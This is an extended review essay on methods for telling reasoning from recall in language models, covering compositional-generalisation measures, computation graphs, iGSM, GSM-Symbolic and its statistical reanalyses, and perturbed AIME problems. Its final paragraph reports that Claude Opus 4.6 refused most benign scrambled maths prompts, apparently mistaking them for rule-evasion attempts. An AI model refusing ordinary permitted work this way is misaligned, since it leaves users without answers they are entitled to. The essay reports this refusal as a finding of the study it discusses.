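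In their main example, the first problem asks for the pressure of 2 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres. The solver recalls the ideal gas law and calculates P = nRT / V, which is about 1 atmosphere. The second asks for the pH, a measure of acidity, of a weak acid with a given concentration C and dissociation constant Kₐ. The solver recalls pH = −log √(KₐC) and gets about 2.9. In both problems, the solver recalls a formula, substitutes values and computes. The equations have different templates, however, because the first needs only multiplication and division, while the second needs a square root and a logarithm. A model could produce the correct pH formula and still fail the problem by mishandling the logarithm.

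Abdaljalil and colleagues took most of their starting problems from three existing benchmarks and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write partners for them in other sciences, which produced 429 candidate pairs. Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each pair from 1 to 5 for equivalent logic, separate knowledge, similar difficulty and complete wording. A pair passed only if every rating was at least 3.5. Of the 217 pairs that passed, Abdaljalil and colleagues kept 144, spread about evenly over the six pairings of physics, chemistry, biology and earth science.

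Two annotators with PhD-level training then checked 50 candidate pairs, half of which the models had accepted. The annotators agreed with each other on 42. Of those, they accepted 16 of the 17 pairs the models had accepted, as well as three the models had rejected.

This is a small audit, and the other two pairs that Abdaljalil and colleagues print also have problems. One pairs a question about the speed of a liquid in a pipe with a question about the flow of a gas through a membrane. The pipe question gives diameters, which the solver must square to compare areas, whereas the membrane question gives the areas. The questions in the other pair ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a given range, first for oxygen intake and then for salt concentration. Both need the same statistics, which violates the condition on separate knowledge. The answer key also gives 0.6247 for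 both, but the correct answer to the second is about 0.878, so a model that solved it correctly would be marked wrong.

### What the one-sided gains mean

Abdaljalil and colleagues ran five comparisons between a reasoning model and a standard one, or between the same model with reasoning switched on and off. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning version solved a problem that the standard version had failed. In total, 69 pairs showed gains, and 63 of these (91.3%) showed a gain on only one of the two problems. They argue that better reasoning should help with both problems in a pair, so they call the one-sided gains "knowledge-dependent" and conclude that reasoning mode mostly helps models retrieve facts.

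They also caution that the percentage is an upper bound. Suppose the standard model already solves the gas problem and fails the acidity problem, while the reasoning model solves both. The reasoning model can't improve on the gas problem, so the pair counts as knowledge-dependent, even if it solved the acidity problem only because it reasoned better. This could happen often, because GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the standard models, already solved more than 60% of the problems.

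The bound may also be very loose. Gains were rare, so few pairs would have a gain on both sides by chance. If each comparison's gains were scattered at random over the 144 pairs, about 2 pairs would have a gain on both sides, and about 97% of the pairs with any gain would have it on only one side. The actual figures were 6 pairs and 91.3%. If anything, this suggests that gains on matched problems tend to occur together, though 6 pairs are too few to be sure.

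Many of the gains may have been noise. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had failed before but failed 20 it had solved. Gemini gained 8 and lost 9. The percentage leaves out the losses, so random changes would mostly show up in it as gains.

Another concern is that about 23% of the requests to the models produced no usable answer, most often because the model reached the length limit. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 29.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Abdaljalil and colleagues used for comparison. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 68.4%, so the lower score probably reflects missing answers more than ability. When Abdaljalil and colleagues kept only the usable answers in their three main comparisons, 34 of 36 gains were still one-sided. This rules out missing answers as the whole explanation, but it does not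 rule out chance or a lack of room for gains.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, reached a more mixed conclusion. They collected science questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little reasoning and right with more. People who reviewed a sample attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning and the rest to missing knowledge. But Li and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall relevant facts. A model's score could improve when they gave it facts from the reasoning of a version trained to reason, even if the model already knew those facts. So recall probably accounts for some of the benefit of reasoning, but the 91.3% is not a good estimate of how much.

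### Different templates for the same problem

The chickens and rabbits can be counted another way. Taking away the 23 extra chickens and their 46 feet leaves 228 feet and equal numbers of both animals. A chicken and a rabbit have 6 feet between them, so there are 38 of each, and adding back the 23 gives 61 chickens. The template is now (d₁ − d₂ × 2) / (2 + 4) + d₂, which looks different from the recorded one, (d₁ + d₂ × 4) / (2 + 4), but is algebraically equal to it.

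Someone who compares templates as written would therefore call this problem structurally new if the reference set contained only the other solution. Zhao and colleagues standardised the order of the terms, so that d₂ + d₁ counts as d₁ + d₂, but this does not merge the two templates. Simplifying the algebra would merge them, but it would also hide the difference between removing the extra chickens and adding enough rabbits to match them.

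Database queries raise the same difficulty. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found 141 groups of equivalent questions in the ATIS data for which people had written different SQL, and had to group them by hand. Their scoring still marked at least one correct answer wrong. The question was which state bordering Pennsylvania has the most people. The reference query sorted the states by population and took the first, whereas the query marked wrong found the largest population and then looked up the state. Sundaram and colleagues suggest recording several equivalent equations for each word problem, which would help with known alternatives but not with solutions nobody had thought of.

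Defining structure by solution template can also lead to the opposite error, treating different problems as the same. Finding the cost of 6 pens at 3 dollars each and counting the possible outfits from 6 shirts and 3 pairs of trousers both use the template d₁ × d₂. A pupil who can solve the first problem may not see why the second requires multiplication.

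## Defining shared structure by computation graph

A computation graph is a diagram of a solution in which the nodes are intermediate values and the arrows show which values are used to calculate each one. Computation graphs let us compare parts of two solutions, whereas solution templates only let us check whether the whole solutions match. Two graphs can share some or all of their nodes, so an item can be partly new.

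### A multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with 7 × 49. Long multiplication works on single digits, so the graph starts with 7, 4 and 9.

| Value | Arrows come from | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 9 | – | Given |
| 63 | 7 and 9 | Multiply |
| 3 | 63 | Keep the last digit |
| 6 | 63 | Carry the rest |
| 28 | 7 and 4 | Multiply |
| 34 | 28 and 6 | Add |
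| 343 | 34 and 3 | Write one after the other |

The longest route runs from 9 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343. It has four arrows, which Dziri and colleagues call a reasoning depth of 4.

Suppose a pupil has practised only 7 × 49 = 343 and 7 × 52 = 364, and the test asks for 7 × 59. The pupil has already worked out that 7 × 9 is 63, which means writing 3 and carrying 6, and that 7 × 5 is 35. Adding 35 and 6 to get 41 is new, and so is the answer, 413. The item is therefore a new combination of mostly familiar parts. Its template is also familiar, because the pupil follows the same steps as for 7 × 49 with different numbers.

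### Familiar parts in new combinations

A test of new combinations is hard to interpret if the parts are new as well. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a way to keep the parts alike and vary only how they combine. They used a computer to generate questions from a set of rules, along with the database query that answers each one. Their graphs record which rules produced a question and its query, not the steps of a calculation. They call the rules atoms and the combinations of rules, which are pieces of the graph, compounds.

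For example, a model might be trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every name, verb and question form occurs equally often in both sets, but the two verbs have swapped question forms.

To measure such differences, let pₖ be the share of the k-th atom or compound in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

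D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

The divergence is 0 if every item has the same share in both sets and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which gives both sets equal weight. For compounds they chose 0.1, because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often.

Suppose there are only two compounds. The first makes up 90% of the training set and 10% of the test set, and the second makes up the rest of each. The divergence is 1 − 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4 with α = 0.5, but only about 0.15 with α = 0.1. If the second compound never appears in training, the divergence with α = 0.1 rises to about 0.87.

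Keysers and colleagues generated CFQ, a collection of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. A program divided half of the questions into training and test sets, adding one question at a time to make the compound divergence as large as possible while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. The compound divergence reached about 0.7. They also tried a version of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' query split, in which no query pattern occurs in both sets, and its compound divergence was only 0.008. Query patterns that are absent from the training set can evidently consist of combinations that occur there in nearly the same proportions.

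Three neural networks answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly after a random split, but only 15% to 19% after the splits with maximum compound divergence. On SCAN, a simpler dataset of commands such as "turn left twice and jump", accuracy fell from about 100% to between 1% and 6%. The networks often left out part of a question, as when one ignored "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer. Accuracy on CFQ fell steadily as the divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for 11% to 22%.

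### What later methods achieved, and a challenge to the measure

Later systems nearly closed the gap on CFQ. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, compared average accuracies on the same three maximum-divergence splits:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| T5-base, a language model with further training on CFQ | 34.6% |
| T5-3B, a larger version | 49.5% |
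| T5-3B with a simplified format for the queries | 83.9% |
| LeAR, a network designed to learn grammars | 90.9% |
| Codex with Drozdov and colleagues' prompting method | 95.0% |

Codex, OpenAI's language model for code, received no further training on CFQ. It first broke each question into simpler ones. A program then searched a pool of 1,000 solved examples, about 1% of the training set, and picked ones that together covered as many of the question's parts as possible. Codex answered the simpler questions in order of increasing complexity, and then the original.

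Codex succeeded partly because the researchers had shown it how to take questions apart. Without that help, it still scored 80.8% on a sample of 500 questions from the easiest of the three splits, using only solved examples and taking the most common answer from 16 attempts. Codex had learned from a great deal of other text and code, so many combinations missing from the CFQ training set may not have been new to it.

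Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, question whether compound divergence explains the difficulty. They argue that it depends instead on how many different ways of building the relevant kind of phrase occur in training. One of their tests uses COGS, a dataset for translating sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences contain phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test sentences use them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". A small network got none of the test sentences right. Accuracy rose to 32% when Moisio and colleagues added another kind of phrase, such as "a man painting the spaceship", to the training data as both subjects and objects, but stayed near zero when they added it only as subjects.

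They also generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN with different amounts of variety. Across these variants, higher compound divergence was associated with higher accuracy, the opposite of what Keysers and colleagues had found. Compound divergence measures how far a test set departs from the training set, but not whether the training set is varied enough for a network to learn which phrases are interchangeable.

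### Whether training contained the steps behind each value

Dziri and colleagues looked at individual items instead of whole datasets. They define the full computation of a value in a graph as the value and everything that leads to it, directly or indirectly. In 7 × 59, the full computation of 41 consists of 7, 5, 9, 63, 6, 35 and 41 and the arrows between them. A full computation counts as seen if an identical piece of graph occurs anywhere in the training examples.

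Dziri and colleagues used this definition to investigate why GPT-3 succeeded on some problems and failed on others. They had trained it further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a certain size. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Having the model write out the steps did not fix this. The full computations for problems it solved correctly appeared in the training examples significantly more often than those for problems it got wrong. The same was true of a second task, choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. They concluded that the model may piece together calculations from its training data instead of applying a general method.

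However, the comparison is flawed because it defines the graph as the one the model wrote, including its mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, no correct training example can contain that piece of the graph or anything calculated from it. Wrong answers would therefore have fewer matches even if familiarity had no effect on accuracy. A fairer test would be to look up the correct graph for every problem.

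The model may not even have used its written steps to reach its answer. When it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training examples, 82.3% of its correct answers came after at least one error in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 remembered some products from its original training data, which they could not search. They acknowledge that their method can establish only a correlation, because they could not access the model's internal workings. Their experiments are also from 2023, when GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

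### Small models on unseen templates

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by training small models from scratch on problems they generated. Their dataset, iGSM, imitates school arithmetic problems. A program draws a random graph of quantities that depend on one another, then describes it in shuffled sentences. It keeps the numbers small by replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23.

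Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give an example problem in which each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The solver has to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, using arithmetic modulo 23. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which reduces to 14. The problem also gives a number of walruses, which the solver doesn't need.

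To ensure that the test problems had new structures, Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template that kept the steps but recorded only the type of each quantity. They then used a formula to convert each template to a number from 0 to 22. Problems whose templates got 0 to 16 went into the training set and the rest went into the test set, so no template could occur in both. Problems with 15 operations alone had at least 7 billion templates, far too many for a small model to memorise.

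The models solved about 99% of new problems with up to 15 operations, the most in any training problem. They also solved many longer ones. Puduppully and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a 124-million-parameter model of the same design. The second and third columns below count a solution only if every step is valid, as Ye and colleagues did.

| Operations | Ye and colleagues, valid solution | Puduppully and colleagues, valid solution | Puduppully and colleagues, right answer |
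|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 77.0% | 83.3% |
| 23 | 76.8% | 39.7% | 58.0% |

The result at the practised length holds up well and is strong evidence against the view that models only match whole solutions to ones they have seen. It also counts against a strict version of Dziri and colleagues' explanation, because the full calculation for a 15-operation problem is almost certainly missing from the training data. Ability on longer problems looks much weaker in the repeat. Accuracy at 23 operations also differed by about ten percentage points between two runs of the same procedure, so a single figure for that length is unreliable.

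The parts were familiar even at the practised length. The formula assigned templates to the two sets more or less at random, as in a query split, so short sequences of steps probably occurred about equally often in both. Compound divergence, as Keysers and colleagues measure it, was therefore most likely small. The models had to assemble familiar steps in a new order, which is a real achievement, but the experiment doesn't show that they could handle unfamiliar kinds of steps.

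Grading only the final answers would have overstated how well the models solved long problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers that Puduppully and colleagues collected came with an invalid solution. In many of these solutions, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to equal the right one. In others, a later multiplication by zero kept the mistake from affecting the answer.

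Puduppully and colleagues also changed only the quantity that the model had to find, leaving the rest of the text the same. In training, the question had always been about the quantity at the end of the chain. With the new question, the share of correct solutions to 20-operation problems that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of those steps belonged to the calculation that the original question would have required.

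### Learning which parts are interchangeable

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, asked what a learner could work out if it saw only inputs and outputs and knew nothing about the graph. In their simplest task, the input is three symbols. A first function combines the first two into a hidden value, and a second function combines that value with the third symbol to give the output:

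output = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Suppose f₁ turns both A B and C D into the same hidden value. The learner sees these examples:

| First two symbols | Third symbol | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A B | P | S |
| C D | P | S |
| A B | Q | T |
| C D | Q | Not shown |

A B and C D gave the same output when followed by P, which suggests they are interchangeable. The learner can therefore guess that C D followed by Q gives T. But this is only one match, and it could be a coincidence.

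Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training examples and the outputs agree in every shared context. Here k is 1. An input is within the k-coverage of the training set if it can be reached from a training example by one or more swaps of k-equivalent fragments. If E F is also interchangeable with C D, then E F followed by Q is covered too, in two swaps from A B followed by Q. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by such swaps, so it can't go beyond coverage.

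They filled in both functions at random for 50 symbols and trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on 10,000 examples. Then they grouped the test items by the highest k at which each was covered. Accuracy rose strongly with k, and the items with the most supporting contexts improved fastest during training. Accuracy on items outside coverage stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate expected from guessing, however long training lasted.

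The rise is more informative than the failure outside coverage, because all the covered items were solvable in principle. Each uncovered item depended on at least one function value that never occurred in training, and since the values were random, nobody could have done better than guess. The failure confirms that the task offered no other way to find the answer, but it isn't evidence of a weakness in the model.

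With 5,000 examples, one shared context was already enough to cover every test item that combined familiar function values, but the model needed about 20,000 examples to solve nearly all of them. Chang and colleagues also proved that a learner that relies only on swaps needs roughly n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples for n symbols. For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. In the experiments, the exponent was between 2.13 and 2.28 for models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models did not need noticeably less data. The Mamba architecture gave a similar result.

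The shape of the graph matters too. In another task, the second symbol also feeds directly into the second function. The pairs A B and C D are then not interchangeable, even if they produce the same hidden value, because B and D can still affect the output differently. GPT-2 failed to master this task under the same training conditions, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. It reached 96% only after 36,000 passes through the data, by treating each second symbol as a separate case. Training the model to write down the hidden value first helped, but did not remove the problem. The graph for 7 × 49 has the same feature, since the 7 is used to compute both 63 and 28.

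### The same item under four definitions

The four approaches give different answers for the pupil who has practised 7 × 49 and 7 × 52 and now faces 7 × 59.

| Approach | What it compares | Is 7 × 59 new? |
|---|---|---|
| Keysers and colleagues | How often combinations occur in two sets | It has no answer for a single item |
| Dziri and colleagues | Each value and all the steps behind it | Partly, from 41 onwards |
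| Ye and colleagues | The whole template | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Inputs within reach by swapping fragments | Yes |

Dziri and colleagues keep the numbers in the graph, whereas Ye and colleagues remove them. Under the first definition, practising 7 × 159 would make the intermediate result 41 in 7 × 59 familiar, because both calculations include 35 + 6. Under the second, 7 × 59 already has a familiar template. For Keysers and colleagues, 7 × 59 would add to a test set's divergence if combining 35 with a carried 6 counted as a compound.

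An item outside coverage can be quite easy for someone who knows the operations. A pupil who knows the times tables and the method can easily work out 7 × 59, although the two practice problems don't show that any two fragments are interchangeable. More practice would hardly help to show this, because 49 and 52 give the same product only when multiplied by zero. The pupil instead applies the same operations to new digits. Chang and colleagues list such reuse as a separate way to generalise, along with knowledge of general properties, such as that 7 × 9 equals 9 × 7. The models trained on iGSM could also reuse a few operations everywhere, which may be why they succeeded on so many unseen templates.

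Coverage also requires more than training on every individual step. In the table of symbols, the learner might have seen A B only with Q and C D only with P. Both hidden values would be the same as before, but the learner could not tell that from the examples. None of these definitions measures how much a solver must add to what it already knows, which is what François Chollet's measure of generalization difficulty is meant to capture.

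### From small models to large ones

Most of these results come from small models that researchers trained from scratch, including the three networks that Keysers and colleagues tested and the models in the work by Moisio, Ye, Puduppully, Chang and their colleagues. The exceptions are Dziri and colleagues, who used GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Drozdov and colleagues, who used Codex. Researchers can establish what is new to these small models because the training data are the whole reference set.

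Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, have been trained on far more varied material, so a combination absent from one dataset may be common in theirs. Moisio and colleagues discuss a study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained language models correctly handled the COGS sentences that small networks fail on, because their pretraining data had included phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects. Large models can also write out intermediate results. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, learning to do this lowered the exponent for a three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76, so the data needed grew much more slowly.

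The successes of small models may not carry over to large models either. The small models were trained on an enormous number of iGSM problems in one format, with every relationship either stated or implied by a small set of categories. Real problems often require the solver to decide which quantities matter and how they are related, so a large model could have been trained on far more text and still have had less systematic practice. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4, and Puduppully and colleagues say that the reliability of frontier models' written reasoning needs to be tested separately.

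## What happens when only the wording, names and numbers change

Evaluators usually can't search a large language model's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in its answers. One way is to make a structure-preserving edit, which changes an item but not the method of solving it. A model that has learned how to divide a baker's rolls into bags should do just as well at dividing pupils among minibuses. If its score falls across many such edits, it was probably relying on surface features of the original items, such as numbers it had seen before.

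This reasoning holds only if the edited items are otherwise as easy as the originals, so the new numbers must be of similar size. The drop in scores must also be larger than chance would produce. Critics of the best-known test of this kind argue that it meets neither condition.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, which made 50 tests of 100 questions. They ran 25 models on every test, from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, then among the strongest. Every prompt contained eight solved examples and asked the model to work step by step.

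For 22 of the 25 models, the average score on the new versions was lower than the score on the original 100 questions. The median drop was 5.9 percentage points. The table gives results for five models, including scores on three harder kinds of question that Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
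|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. When they changed only the names, scores varied from one set of questions to the next but stayed centred near the original score. Changing the numbers lowered scores more and made them vary more, and changing both had the largest effect.

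Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also concluded, more broadly, that language models do not reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, rather than repeating steps seen before. But the new versions of the questions have only surface novelty, so by this definition even a perfect score would not have demonstrated reasoning. Only failures could count as evidence of whether the models reason, and only if the models failed because they could not reason logically.

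### Added clauses and irrelevant remarks

The versions with added clauses do not test dependence on surface features, because they change the structure. In one question, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes. The solver then has to split the call into three parts, and the total becomes 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces the total to $18.

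Scores predictably fall as problems get longer, but Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it significant that accuracy fell faster with each added clause. They also acknowledged that one clause can add more than one step. In the phone example, the first added clause requires three more operations, and the second adds a condition to check.

Irrelevant remarks differ from the other changes because they can require the solver to decide whether an added number belongs in the calculation. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly small. The correct calculation is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

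Phi-3-mini's score fell from 85% to 18% on these questions. Giving the models eight solved versions of the same question, all without the remark, mostly did not help. This is some evidence against the view that models copy familiar solutions, because the prompt contained the right solution eight times.

Some of the answers are clearly wrong. One question lists what Liam buys at today's prices, asks what he should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Other answers are harder to judge, since a reader may reasonably assume that a teacher who mentions small kiwis wants them left out.

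A rerun in March 2026 tried to separate truly irrelevant remarks from the rest. Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions with remarks were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks, which gave 945 usable questions. On the full set, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as far as the 2024 results would suggest. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was truly irrelevant and approved only 117 questions. On those, the models lost no more than about 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

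The rerun makes the 2024 drop look much less like a failure of reasoning, but the filter may have been too strict. It removed "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most people would ignore when working out today's price. A language model may label a remark ambiguous for the same reasons that the remark misleads other language models. If so, the filter would remove the questions those models fail. If Claude Opus 4.6's judgments had been used instead, the filter would have kept 36% of the questions rather than 12%.

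### Telling a real drop from chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that a model's score varied by 12 points or more between sets of questions that differed only in names and numbers. In 2025, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov calculated how much variation to expect by chance. They published the analysis as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

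If a model has the same chance p of answering each of N questions correctly, the number of correct answers has a variance of N × p × (1 − p). For 100 questions and p = 0.8, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 questions, so scores between 72% and 88% would be ordinary. The observed scores varied slightly less than the formula predicts, probably because every set used the same 100 templates and some of those were easy in every version. The formula also explains why scores varied more on the longer problems, since the standard deviation rises from 3 points when a model gets 90% right to 5 points when it gets 50% right.

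Mirzadeh and colleagues replied, in a later version of their paper, that this misses the point. They argued that someone should get every version of a question right if they understand it and every version wrong if they don't. They showed that Gemma 2 9B sometimes solved a question but failed it when only the names were changed. This is a fair reply to the claim that the variation is uninteresting. A model with an 80% chance of solving each version is inconsistent, and harder arithmetic can't be the reason when only the names change. But the reply doesn't support the claim that the average score fell.

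Each model's original score is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the new versions, 82.1%, is inside that range. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact, and they accept that most of their results are not statistically significant if that score is treated as uncertain.

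In the ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova and colleagues compared the two scores for each model with Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. To look for a decline across models, they picked two sets of seven models from different families, because related models are likely to behave alike. A drop as consistent as the observed one would occur by chance about 2% of the time for one set and 4% for the other. This is weak evidence of a general decline.

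Fisher's test ignores the pairing between each new version and its original, and using the pairs can make a real drop easier to detect. Suppose a model solves 88 of 100 original questions and 82 of the edited versions. If it lost six questions and gained none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six flips of a fair coin all land the same way only about 3% of the time. But if it lost 16 and gained 10, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Both cases produce the same two scores, so the scores alone can't show whether the edit mattered.

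### Did the new numbers make the questions harder?

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the one template printed in full could not produce its own original question. In that question, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, which the solver has to find. The template allowed only totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, which excluded both the original total of 62 and the original answer of 14.

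To estimate the effect of larger numbers, they measured how often two models correctly added numbers of different lengths. For the toy question, they predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers like the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with the template's larger numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. One template isn't enough to establish how much larger numbers mattered across all 100, but it shows that they could matter a good deal for some models.

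Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that the numbers were still small enough for the models to handle. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference compounds when a solution contains several equations. If a solution had four equations and errors were independent, the chance of getting all four right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, so the additional arithmetic errors would lower the score by a little over 2 points.

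Other researchers reran the test in 2026 on 20 of the original open models and took the pairs into account. They used a mixed-effects model, which in its basic form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + uₜ + b × E

Here p is the chance of a right answer, uₜ measures how easy template t is for the model, and E is 0 for an original question and 1 for an edited one. The number b measures the effect of the edit after allowing for differences between templates. The researchers re-estimated b on up to 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see how uncertain it was.

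Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the edited questions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was statistically significant for eight models. After a further correction for the risk of false alarms across 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. Some of the other drops may still be real, since 20 tests at the usual threshold would produce only about one false alarm on average. However, every model answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be a little easier than the edited versions, nearly all the models would score lower on the edited versions.

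The new questions contained larger numbers overall. When the researchers added number size to the formula, the edit still had a significant effect for only four of the eight models. They also changed the format of the solved examples in the prompt, and most of the drops disappeared. The clearest case was Phi-2, which solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants when it wrote a short Python program for each question and the computer did the arithmetic. Its difficulty had evidently been with calculation rather than with finding the method.

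The researchers could explain the results of two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, only by reliance on learned patterns. This conclusion is tentative because they reached it by elimination and neither model showed a significant drop with any other prompt format.

The rerun also casts doubt on the most extreme results from 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma 7B fell from 50% to 25.6% and that Llama 3 8B rose from 61% to 74.6%. In the rerun, Gemma 7B stayed at 48% and Llama 3 8B fell from 55% to 47.4%. In the original results, five basic models each have the same score on the new versions as their counterpart with further training to follow instructions. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B both belong to such pairs, so a copying error is likely. These two models also account for two of the four significant results in the analysis by Ivanova and colleagues.

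### Searching for the hardest numbers

An average over random versions can hide particular versions that a model reliably gets wrong. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for such versions. One of their templates asks how long a cook needs to peel and sauté a number of shrimp. If she peels 6 a minute and sautés them in batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, 90 shrimp take 90 / 6 + 90 / 30 × 10 = 45 minutes. The template allows thousands of other combinations, too many to try all of them on every model.

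Their method first collects the model's solutions to versions it answered correctly. It represents each solution by the average of the model's internal activity while writing it, and measures how far the solution to a new version lies from that group. Wrong solutions usually lie farther away. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer had a larger distance than a right one in 80% of comparisons. The search then changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions that seem hardest for the model.

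Versions found this way lowered scores up to five times as much as random ones did. The templates came from GSM-Symbolic and two similar collections on finance and engineering. The models were from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, all released in 2024. Mondorf and colleagues also found that training on difficult versions made models more consistent than training on easy ones did.

The edits left the steps of the solution unchanged but may have changed the amount of work. In Mondorf and colleagues' examples, moderately difficult versions typically led to small arithmetic slips, and only the most difficult ones led to a badly wrong approach. A search for the worst case is also bound to find a larger drop than a random sample. It can show that a model has weak spots, which matters to anyone relying on it, but not how often an ordinary question would hit one. It also can't show whether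 a weak spot comes from an unfamiliar surface or from awkward numbers.

### Scrambled text and frontier models

School arithmetic has become too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics contest for school students. It kept all the numbers the same and altered the text in 13 ways. Some changes were mild, such as putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or replacing words with their opposites and supplying a key. Others reversed every word, mixed two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text in a grid to be read down one column and up the next. In nearly all cases, the prompt explained how to undo the change.

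| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's result has little to do with mathematics, because it refused to answer most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its rules.

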